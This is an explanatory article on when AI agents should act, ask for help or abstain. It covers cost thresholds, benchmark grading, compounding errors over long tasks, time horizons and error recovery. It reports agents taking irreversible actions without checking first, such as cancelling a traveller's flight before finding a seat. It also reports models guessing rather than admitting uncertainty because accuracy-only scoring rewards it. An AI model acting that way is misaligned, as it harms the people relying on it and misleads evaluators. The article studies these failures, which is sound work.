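# How the value of abstaining changes with task length, compounding errors and reversibility

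## Acting, asking and stopping: the decision at a single step

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions through other software, such as searching databases, editing files, sending messages and buying things. Many tasks take dozens or hundreds of steps, and the later steps build on the earlier ones. At each step the agent can act on its best guess, stop, or ask a person. Acting saves time, but a wrong action can do serious damage, especially when nobody can undo it. Whether stopping or asking is worth more on longer tasks, as is commonly believed, depends on how rewards and errors are structured. The reasons are easiest to see by starting with a single step.

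A traveller tells a booking agent to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent can cancel first and then look for a seat, or cancel only once it has found one. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, a benchmark of whether agents know when to hold back, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw leading models cancel first, find no suitable seat and then report that the rebooking had failed. The traveller was left with neither the old flight nor a new one, so the report was accurate but came too late to help. Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, which leaves the world as it was, the cancellation had already lost the traveller's booking.

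### Ways of holding back

Abstention means withholding an action or an answer, whether by stopping, declining, or asking before going on. Suppose the agent does look first, and finds only aisle seats. It could leave the booking alone, report what it found and end the task (stopping). It could ask the traveller whether an aisle seat will do (clarification), which gets the missing information while the agent keeps control of the task. Or it could pass the decision to a human travel clerk or a stronger system (deferral).

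The right choice among these depends on what the agent lacks. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) match clarification to ambiguity in the request, and retrieval or deferral to missing knowledge. The traveller knows whether an aisle seat is acceptable but may not know whether the airline will refund the fare, so asking them about the refund could use up their patience without getting an answer.

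Liu and colleagues use a stricter definition of abstaining when they score agents. The agent must explicitly refuse or ask, so stopping silently does not count, nor does taking the critical action while expressing doubts about it. The second exclusion matters for any calculation of harm, because expressing doubt about a cancellation does not reduce the harm it causes.

Confidence, written p, is the agent's probability that its next action is right. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of the actions to which it gives 90% confidence, nine in ten turn out right. Calibration alone does not make confidence useful. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent that always reports its overall success rate is perfectly calibrated, but its reports do not help identify which actions are risky.

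### The action threshold

Let D be the cost of a wrong action compared with a right one, and let c be the cost of one request for help, including the person's time and the delay. Assume for now that the helper always knows the answer. An agent that acts is wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p)D on average. Asking costs c whatever happens. Asking is therefore better when

(1 − p)D > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c/D.

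The quantity 1 − c/D is the action threshold, the confidence above which acting is better than asking.

Suppose a completed rebooking is worth $100 to the traveller. Cancelling when there is no seat to move to forfeits that $100 and forces the traveller to pay $300 extra for a last-minute ticket, so D is $400. A question takes a few minutes of the traveller's attention, worth $10. The threshold is 1 − 10/400, or 0.975. If the agent is 95% sure of finding a seat, cancelling carries an expected loss of $20, more than the $10 for a question, so it should ask. At 99%, the expected loss is $4, so it should go ahead.

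The threshold gives the right choice but does not show how much is at stake. The net gain from asking, (1 − p)D − c, measures the stakes. The table holds the price of a question at $10 and varies the cost of a wrong action.

| Cost of a wrong action (D) | Action threshold | Net gain from asking at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.5 | −$9 |
| $100 | 0.9 | −$5 |
| $400 | 0.975 | $10 |
| $1,000 | 0.99 | $40 |
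| $10,000 | 0.999 | $490 |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs and levels off near 1, but the net gain from asking keeps growing in proportion to D. If a wrong action costs no more than a question, the threshold is zero or below and the agent should never ask.

The same formula applies to searching for seats, because a search amounts to asking a very cheap helper. If a search costs one cent and its results are reliable, the program should cancel without searching only if the probability that a seat is available is above 0.999975. Few programs could justify that much confidence about seats they have not looked for, so cancelling first was a mistake even if a seat was probably available.

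If nobody is around to answer, the agent can still stop, which means leaving the booking alone and giving up the $100 the task is worth. Acting is better than stopping when the agent's probability of being right is above 1 − 100/400, or 0.75. An agent that is 85% sure should therefore ask if someone can answer and cancel the booking if nobody can. At 60%, it should ask if it can and otherwise leave the booking alone.

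### Chow's rule and what it assumes

This calculation is much older than language models. Chow (1957) treated the design of character-reading machines as a problem of statistical inference and weighted errors, rejections and correct recognitions. Chow's 1970 paper on the tradeoff between errors and rejections is the usual reference for Chow's rule. In Lin and colleagues' version, a classifier loses 1 for a wrong label and a smaller amount λ for declining to label. It should decline whenever its most probable label has a probability below 1 − λ, which is the action threshold with D set to 1.

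The rule requires fairly little self-knowledge from the agent. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a rejection cost of 0.2 puts the threshold at 0.8. If the classifier can establish that its probability of being correct exceeds 0.8, its decision is the same whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96.

Later versions allow more general costs. In *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), a right answer can also have a cost, and the threshold depends on how much more rejecting costs than being right, divided by how much more being wrong costs than being right. When a right answer costs nothing, this ratio is c/D, the chance of error that the agent can tolerate. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general rule, under which the system declines when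 the expected loss from answering is at least c. This rule suits agents because their mistakes vary in size. Suppose the booking agent sees a 1% chance of losing the flight, which would cost $400, and a separate 10% chance of picking a worse seat, which would cost $20. The expected loss is $4 plus $2, which is less than the price of a question, so the agent should act even though it is only 89% sure of getting everything right.

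All of these versions assume a single decision with fixed costs that the agent knows in advance. They also assume accurate probabilities, though *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* acknowledges that exact ones are impossible to obtain in practice. If an agent reports 98% confidence but is right only 90% of the time, it clears the 0.975 threshold and cancels. Its real expected loss is then $40, which is $30 more than the cost of asking.

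Uninformative confidence also costs money. If 80 of 100 cancellations are certain to go well and the other 20 each have a 75% chance, an agent that reports the average, 95%, for all of them is calibrated. Under the rule, it asks 100 times, which costs $1,000. An agent that can tell the two groups apart asks 20 times, which costs $200.

### Why accuracy-only grading pushes the threshold to zero

Developers choose and tune models largely by their test scores. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most of these tests reward guessing. The typical test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A wrong answer and an abstention each score one point less than a right answer, so D and c both equal 1 and the action threshold is zero. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score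 than "I don't know".

They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and stating the penalty in the question. Answering then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p exceeds t. The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 for 3 points and 0.9 for 9 points. The flight example has the same 3-to-1 ratio of loss to gain as the second case. The traveller gains $100 if the rebooking works and loses $300 if it fails, so the threshold for acting rather than stopping was also 0.75. The SAT, the American university entrance test, used to penalise wrong answers, and other large examinations have done the same.

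The grading rule can greatly distort a comparison between models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, got 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if each error lost a point, it would score about −56 points per hundred questions against −5 for GPT-5-mini. o4-mini's higher accuracy did not reflect greater knowledge, since when the instructions told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%.

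The same team tried a simple fix on four leading models of early 2026. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Errors fell for all four, but so did accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the fix. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy dropped from 71% to 61%, while the score with a one-point penalty for errors rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

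This is good evidence about incentives but weaker evidence about causes. Kalai and colleagues changed prompts and scoring rules but did not train any models, so the experiment cannot show that better grading would produce models that abstain well. Stating the penalty was not enough to make models abstain well. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models in their ordinary form scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but still answered too many questions they were likely to get wrong.

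Grading an agent only on whether it completes the task works the same way. SWE-bench, a widely used set of real programming problems, gives credit when the agent's patch passes the tests. Kalai and colleagues note that it does not distinguish a wrong patch from a response that admits uncertainty. A booking benchmark built the same way would give zero both to an agent that leaves the flight alone and says why and to one that strands the traveller, so the score would not reflect the $300 of damage.

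Adding a simulated user who answers questions does not fix this, because a completion score doesn't count the user's time. That sets c to zero and raises the threshold to 1, so the agent scores best by asking about everything. With or without the simulated user, the score leaves out a downside that matters to the person using the agent.

### When the step belongs to a chain

A penalty written into a test is the same for every question, but Lin and colleagues observe that an agent's alternatives, their costs and the chance of recovery can all change during a long task. D therefore depends on what comes after the step. If a booking agent gets the travel date wrong at its second step and then arranges a hotel, a car and a dinner around that date, all three bookings are wrong too. The same mistake on the dinner alone would spoil one evening.

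The benefit of asking also depends on timing, since a question can save a flight only if it comes before the cancellation. Even a timely answer corrects only one step, and a correct step is worth little if the task will probably fail later. A longer task can therefore make a mistake more harmful, because more work rests on it, but it can also make a correct step less valuable, because more can still go wrong. Which effect is larger depends partly on how likely a long chain of steps is to come out right.

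## How small error rates combine over many steps

The simplest way to estimate a long task's chance of success is to multiply the chances that each step succeeds. If a task has n dependent steps and each succeeds with probability p, this product rule gives pⁿ. The number of dependent steps, n, is the task's horizon. At 99% per step, the estimate is about 61% for 50 steps, 37% for 100 and 13% for 200.

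The rule also implies that an agent can complete a task of ln(s)/ln(p) steps at a chosen success rate s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains in single-step accuracy can matter a great deal. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task that an agent completes half the time.

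| Success per step | Over 50 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 200 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 0.6% | under 0.01% | 14 |
| 99% | 61% | 37% | 13% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 78% | 61% | 37% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 693 |

To complete 200 steps nine times in ten, an agent needs a success rate of about 99.95% per step.

The assumptions behind these figures can easily fail for a booking agent. The rule treats steps as failing independently, but one wrong travel date can spoil several bookings. It uses a constant error rate, but paying with a foreign card may go wrong more often than looking up a timetable. It also treats every error as absorbing, meaning that no later step can repair it, but airlines often let travellers change a wrong seat.

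### The hazard of each step

An exact version of the rule drops independence and the constant rate, and keeps only the assumption that errors are absorbing. It uses each step's hazard, written λ, which is the probability that the step fails given that all earlier steps succeeded. Lin and colleagues write the probability that the whole task succeeds as

R = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ).

This holds however strongly the steps depend on one another, because each hazard already takes the earlier steps into account.

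Suppose a booking takes nine search steps with an error rate of 1% each and a payment step with an error rate of 10%. The chance of success is 0.99⁹ × 0.9, or 82%. A helper who guarantees one of the search steps raises it only to 83%, while a helper who guarantees the payment step raises it to 91%. Applying the average error rate of 1.9% to every step gives nearly the same overall chance of success, but it obscures the fact that asking for help is most useful at the payment step.

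An agent's chance of finishing a task without error is the product of its chances of success on each remaining step. With a constant 1% chance of error per step, an agent that has completed 60 steps of a 100-step task without error has a 67% chance of finishing, up from 37% at the start.

The hazard, meaning the chance of a first error at a given step, is hard to measure late in a task because only runs with no earlier error can be used to estimate it. With a constant hazard of 1%, about 134 of 1,000 runs are still free of errors after 200 steps, and only one or two of those will fail at the next step.

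### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated whole

Agents usually report a confidence for each step, not a hazard. Multiplying these confidences can give a badly wrong estimate of the task's success rate, even if each one is calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step task decided by one fair coin toss. In one version, both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, so the task succeeds half the time. In the other, step 1 succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails, so the task never succeeds. Each step succeeds half the time in both versions, so an agent that reports 50% at each step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying its reports gives 25% in both versions, while the true success rates are 50% and 0%.

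The hazards give the right answers. Step 1 has a hazard of one half in both versions. If step 1 succeeds, the coin must have landed heads, so step 2 has a hazard of 0 in one version and 1 in the other.

The longer the task, the more its actual success rate can differ from the product rule's estimate. Suppose each of 100 steps goes right in 99% of runs. The product rule gives a success rate of 37%, but the actual rate could be anywhere from 0%, if every run contains exactly one failure, to 99%, if all the failures occur in the same 1% of runs. Knowing the accuracy of each step is not enough to determine the actual rate.

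Lin and colleagues consider a definition that would remove this problem, in which a step counts as right only if the task can still succeed after it. When the two steps need opposite sides of the coin, step 1 would always count as wrong, and the product would correctly be zero. But an agent cannot apply this definition while it works, because to know whether the task can still succeed, it would already need the estimate it is trying to make.

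### Dependence and overconfidence in real runs

Lin and colleagues measured how strongly steps depend on one another by running a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, through 512 attempts at simulated household tasks from the ALFWorld benchmark. Each attempt was limited to 50 steps. A step counted as right if it did not increase the number of actions needed to finish the task, as calculated by the benchmark's planner.

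Based on the product of the steps' average success rates, 49% of runs should have been error-free after 20 steps and 14% after 50. The actual figures were 62% and 27%. They were higher because errors clustered in some runs, partly because some games were harder than others. Among repeated attempts at the same game, the correlation between a step's success and an error-free record up to that point was only 0.035, though it was considerably larger under stricter definitions of a correct step.

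This kind of dependence makes the product rule too pessimistic, but overconfidence on single steps can easily outweigh this effect. If an agent reports 99% confidence on steps that it gets right 98% of the time, it will predict a 37% chance of success over 100 steps but succeed only 13% of the time. In an experiment with chains of four unrelated questions, Lin and colleagues found average gaps between confidence and accuracy of 16 to 20 percentage points on single questions. Multiplying the confidences produced gaps of 36 to 53 points for whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, the correlation had about a tenth of the effect of the compounded overconfidence.

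At each step, an agent can instead state how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues collected such forecasts in the household tasks and in HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches. The table compares the average forecast with the actual success rate of the runs that reached the same point. Positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Model and task | Early gap (percentage points) | Late gap (percentage points) |
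|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30 | +83 |

All four became more overconfident as the task went on, although the late figure for Gemini rests on only 13 forecasts. In the household tasks, easy games ended early and successfully, so most of the runs still going near the limit were failing, and the agents did not lower their forecasts enough to reflect this. But both models in the household tasks were underconfident about their individual steps, so correcting one kind of confidence would not have corrected the other.

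Pooling forecasts from all stages hides much of the problem. For Qwen2.5-32B, the pooled calibration error was 12.5 points, which averaged early underconfidence with later overconfidence. After Lin and colleagues adjusted the forecasts to match observed success rates across all stages, the pooled error fell to 2.8 points, but the late overconfidence hardly changed. A developer who checked only the pooled figure would trust the agent too much in the later stages.

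A run's step count can predict success better than the agent's own forecast. In the household tasks, scores based on step count ranked a successful run above a failed one 76% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen's forecasts. Llama's forecasts did so only 29% of the time, which is worse than chance. Step counts compared less favourably with forecasts on HotpotQA, where most runs were short and similar in length.

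There is no settled way to combine signals from separate steps. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared many methods on five models and four sets of tool-use tasks, and found no family of methods that was reliable for every model and task. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom support tasks, the probability that the model gave to its first action ranked successful runs above failed ones 23% of the time, while the average over all its actions did so 73% of the time, though such individual figures are imprecise. *UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) does better than several methods built for single answers by separating the uncertainty of the current decision from the uncertainty inherited from earlier ones. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that later steps may treat an earlier tentative judgment as a fact if its uncertainty is not passed on.

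### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

One reason errors cluster is that a language model usually reads the record of the task so far, including its own mistakes, before each new step. Sinha and colleagues tested whether seeing earlier mistakes makes further ones more likely. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so it measured only how reliably a model can repeat a simple step.

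The first experiment tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest performed the first step almost perfectly. Within 15 turns, however, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models lasted longer, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

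To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced each model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the history had no errors, which suggests that the length of the history was itself a problem. It fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but their larger size did not stop them from making more mistakes after a history full of errors. The versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing a pattern, or that removing their earlier reasoning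 from the record made each turn more independent.

Most leading models now reason before acting, so they may largely avoid self-conditioning. The evidence is limited, because the self-conditioning experiment included only one family of reasoning models, Qwen3. For other leading models of 2025, the researchers measured how many additions each could perform in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the product rule, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 additions, but it does not show how the model behaves after an error.

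Self-conditioning also seems to occur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues judged from written descriptions of failed runs that similar behaviour contributed to about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of research questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld. They acknowledge that deciding which steps were right in these tasks is subjective.

Self-conditioning starts only after a mistake, so it cannot explain why so few runs of the addition task stayed free of errors. If the first mistake already makes a task fail, later ones cannot lower its chance of success. Self-conditioning matters most when the agent could still recover, or when each further mistake does more harm.

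### Time horizons and the half-life hypothesis

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so a hazard per step is hard to compare across tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) instead measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR, the authors' organisation, tests what AI agents can do. It fits a curve to each agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths and reports the length at which the curve crosses 50%, called the agent's 50% time horizon. This horizon is measured in human working time, so it differs from the horizon n used above and from the time the agent itself spends working.

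METR counts work as one long task only if people cannot easily split it into independent pieces. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks, because a mistake in one does not affect the others.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested that success rates may fall on longer tasks because they contain more steps that could end the attempt. If each minute of human work carries the same risk of failure, the 50% time horizon, h, acts like a half-life, and the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would then succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks.

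Under this hypothesis, high reliability is possible only on tasks much shorter than h. A task with an 80% success rate is about a third of h long, and one with a 99% success rate is about h/69 long. The number 69 also appears in the first table, because 69 stretches of work that are each 99% reliable have about a one-half chance of all succeeding.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Under the half-life hypothesis, which assumes a constant hazard rate, its 99% horizon would be only 2 minutes. Newer models have much longer horizons, but the estimates are much less precise. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Understanding AI reports that the interval for its 50% horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Under the same hypothesis, its 99% horizon could be anywhere from 4 minutes to almost an hour. When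 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes the problem to its tests, which contain few tasks that the latest models cannot do.

A model with a 16-hour time horizon at 50% reliability would have a horizon of about 14 minutes at 99% reliability. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon was doubling about every 207 days. At that pace, models would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a particular length about three and a half years after they reached 50%. These figures are extrapolations, because METR does not report 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the results.

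### Evidence against a constant hazard

The measured 80% horizons do not fit Ord's hypothesis well. If the hazard were constant, they would be 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizons, but Kwa and colleagues found them to be 4 to 6 times shorter. For GPT-5, a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, whereas *tdko's shortform* gives METR's figure as 25 minutes. The agents failed on fairly short tasks more often than their half-lives would suggest.

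One interpretation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes how Fergus Hamilton fitted a more flexible Weibull curve, whose shape parameter is 1 if the hazard is constant and below 1 if it falls. Hamilton estimated values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. In February 2026, Ord abandoned the original hypothesis and concluded that hazards systematically decline during a task.

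Zhao objects that these curves cannot show what happens within a task, because they combine tasks of different difficulty. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, but half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. In the first hour, 28% of attempts fail. By the tenth hour, nearly all attempts at the hard tasks have already failed, and only 7% of the remaining attempts fail in that hour. The overall hazard has fallen steeply without changing within any task.

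A model with an average success rate of one half can still succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao avoids the problem by using repeated attempts at the same task. With a constant hazard, two independent attempts at a one-hour task face the same total hazard as one attempt at a comparable two-hour task, so the chance that both short attempts succeed should equal the chance that the long one does. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour of the long attempt is riskier than the first, and the chance that both short attempts succeed should be higher.

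Zhao applied this test to METR's published data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older data release, the results for all five leading models pointed to a hazard that rises, at least on average over part of the task. The newer release gave weaker support. Three of the five leading models with suitable data showed the same pattern when Zhao compared attempts from different batches. None of the ten leading models showed it clearly when Zhao used only tasks whose lengths were measured by timing people.

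The result depends on several assumptions, including that repeated attempts at the same task fail independently and that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. It also treats a long task as a short one that continues for longer. If long tasks are harder from the start, beyond what the extra human time reflects, the same pattern could appear even if the hazard doesn't rise as the agent works. Running agents on the same task cut to several lengths would help separate these explanations.

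Evidence against a constant hazard also makes the factor of 69 doubtful. METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length. On such a curve, if the 80% horizon is 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is roughly 100 to 380 times shorter. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, that would be between 2.5 and 10 minutes, instead of the 14 minutes that a factor of 69 gives. This estimate is also an extrapolation, and it describes an average over tasks, some of which the agent may always complete.

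For an agent partway through a task, the cause of the pattern matters more than the average. If tasks differ in difficulty but each has a constant hazard, a long run without errors suggests that the task is one of the easier ones. In the example with two half-lives, an agent that has worked correctly for nine hours has a 93% chance of getting through the tenth, compared with 72% for the first hour of a new task. If the hazard instead rises during each task, the agent may need help most in the later steps.

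## What one wrong step costs, depending on what follows it

The value of help at a step depends on how likely a mistake is and how much would be lost if one happened. In the flight example, a wrong action always cost $400. In a longer task, the loss from a mistake can rise or fall with the number of steps left, depending on whether the reward comes all at once or as the task goes along, how soon anyone notices the mistake, and whether it does damage outside the task. These differences appear even when the agent has a constant 1% chance of error at each step.

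### One prize at the end

Some tasks give no credit for partial work. One example is Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks that *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses to study failing agents. A run passes only if the computer's final state satisfies the tests.

In such a task, an absorbing error loses the continuation value, written W. This is the expected value of the rest of the task if the current step goes right. With a prize of V, m steps still to come and an error rate of λ at each,

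W = V(1 − λ)ᵐ.

If the agent earns $100 for completing the task, a mistake on the last step loses the full $100. A mistake with 100 steps left loses $37 on average, because the agent had only a 37% chance of getting through those steps.

Early mistakes cost little here only because the agent is unreliable. If its error rate fell to 0.1%, a mistake with 100 steps left would cost $90. More reliable agents make fewer mistakes but lose more money on each early one.

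Longer tasks often have larger prizes, but this offsets the effect only up to a point. If the prize is $1 for every step in the task, a mistake on the first step costs about $31 in a 50-step task and $37 in a 100-step task. The cost then falls to $27 for 200 steps and $7 for 400.

### Value that accrues at each step

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated vending business in which every model tested had some runs that derailed through misread delivery schedules, forgotten orders or repeated loops. If a mistake like this stops sales for good in the second week, the business loses the income from every later week, whereas the same mistake in the last week costs it very little.

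Suppose each correct step earns $1 until the first error, after which the agent earns nothing. It earns the dollar for step t only if steps 1 to t all go right, which has a probability of 0.99ᵗ. Its expected earnings over n steps are

0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ = 99(1 − 0.99ⁿ).

This comes to about $63 over 100 steps and $86 over 200. On average, errors lose about 37 of the 100 steps and 114 of the 200, so doubling the length roughly triples the loss. If each error affected only its own step, the average loss would be 1 step out of 100 and 2 out of 200.

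Real agents fall between these extremes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using desktop software and websites. Without outside help, the agents repaired 54.8% of the errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. The median repair took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the slowest took 78 and 48.

Many errors therefore add only a few steps, but those left unrepaired can cause a run to fail. Agents completed 60% of the runs in which they repaired every error, 21% of those in which they repaired none, and 18% of those in which they repaired only some. Differences in task difficulty may explain part of this gap, since errors in easier tasks are easier to repair and success is more likely anyway.

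### The quadratic bound

The standard analysis of this kind of loss comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's decisions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the program's errors can compound, and gave a bound on the extra cost that grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters. If J is the expected total cost over n steps, then

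J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + n²ε.

At each of the n steps, the learner has a probability of about ε of making its first mistake. A mistake can put it in a situation the expert never demonstrated, where it may lose up to 1 on each remaining step. At most n steps remain, so the bound is n × ε × n, or εn².

Some problems do show this quadratic growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. If the program is wrong 1% of the time when it sees the correct previous item, their formula gives about 29 errors in 100 steps and 76 in 200 when it relies on its own previous output.

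The bound is informative only when errors are rare. At a 1% error rate per step, it allows a loss of all 100 steps in a 100-step task and an impossible 400 steps in a 200-step task. The exact loss with absorbing errors nearly quadruples between 10 and 20 steps but only triples between 100 and 200, because most long runs have already failed and further errors add little loss.

Whether the bound grows with the square of the task's length also depends on how the task gives out reward. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the bound as the largest possible total reward, times the number of steps, times the error rate. If every step earns a reward, the largest possible total grows with the length, so the bound is quadratic. If the total is fixed, as with a single prize, the bound grows only in proportion to the length. With a $100 prize, absorbing errors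 cost an expected $63 over 100 steps and $87 over 200, and can never cost more than $100.

### What an expert can change

A learner that has seen only an expert's runs has no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell address this with an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner attempts the task, and the expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reaches. The learner then trains on all the examples collected so far and tries again.

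Ross and colleagues show that if a learner errs with probability ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost over n steps is at most unε. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always make up for a mistake at a cost of 3, then at 1% error per step the bound is 3 over 100 steps and 6 over 200. If the mistake is absorbing, u can be as large as n and the bound again grows with the square of the number of steps, so access to an expert reduces the bound only when errors are recoverable.

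Foster and colleagues also question whether the learner needs this access. They studied learners that use the same decision rule throughout a task and copy an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. Recorded demonstrations are enough to avoid the quadratic growth when these learners are trained with logarithmic loss, a common objective, because the analysis limits the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run. Better training makes mistakes rarer, but the learner still loses everything after an absorbing mistake.

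Practice on their own mistakes seems to help current language-model agents. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small programming agents on runs in which the agent and a larger teacher model took turns at random. The teacher supplied the action to learn at every step, but it carried out fewer of the steps itself as training went on. The smaller agent solved 27.3% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 22.9% after training only on the teacher's runs. The larger agent solved 29.8%, compared with 23.4%.

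*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes a variant in which the expert model takes over at a random point and continues from the learner's history. Both methods still depend on errors being recoverable, because an expert can't demonstrate a recovery when none is possible.

### Hidden errors and late discovery

An error that the agent could fix immediately may do a lot of harm if nobody notices it for a while. In one run that Zhao and colleagues examined, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without printing an error, so the agent assumed it had worked and wrote every page in the wrong folder. The first sign of trouble came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository.

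If an agent finds an error d steps after making it, and a share s of those steps relied on the wrong result, it has to redo 1 + sd steps. For example, a wrong exchange rate found after 50 more lines of a budget could spoil all 50, or only the one line in a foreign currency.

Whether the amount of rework grows faster than the task depends on when the work is checked. Suppose every step builds on the ones before, so the agent must redo everything from the first error onwards. If the only check comes at the end, the expected rework is 37 steps in a 100-step task and 114 in a 200-step task, the same figures as when absorbing errors stop the earnings. If a reliable check every ten steps finds any error made so far, the expected rework falls to about 5 and 11 steps, assuming the repeated work is correct.

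Errors in failed runs are often discovered late. Zhao and colleagues traced 1,184 failed coding runs with a median length of 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, the run became unrecoverable around step 12, and the first visible sign of failure appeared around step 16. By "unrecoverable" they mean only that the agent never recovered, so a person might still have fixed the misplaced website by moving its pages.

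In 24% of the failed runs, the agent detected that something was wrong but spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem. These runs accounted for 39% of the steps wasted after recovery had become impossible.

Looking only at failed runs exaggerates how often errors stay hidden. In the same study, 71% of successful runs also contained at least one error, and the median recovery took five steps.

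How soon an error is discovered depends partly on the feedback the agent receives. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied the first mistakes in 2,518 runs. Software-engineering agents failed to notice the mistake through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, yet these agents still solved the task 72% of the time. Rahman and colleagues credit the failing tests and error messages that exposed problems the agents had missed. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19% of the time. They had less feedback to confirm whether a repair had worked. The tasks also differed in other ways, so feedback may not explain the whole difference.

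### Why confidence makes an error dearer

An agent that is sure of a result has no reason to check it before going on, so a mistake can stay in place until something visibly breaks. Acting on an unverified assumption was the most common cause of decisive errors in Zhao and colleagues' study, at 30.7%. In one run, an agent saw a message that `sudo`, a program for running commands with administrator rights, was missing. Without checking what its account could do, it concluded that it lacked permission and set up a shared folder in the wrong place.

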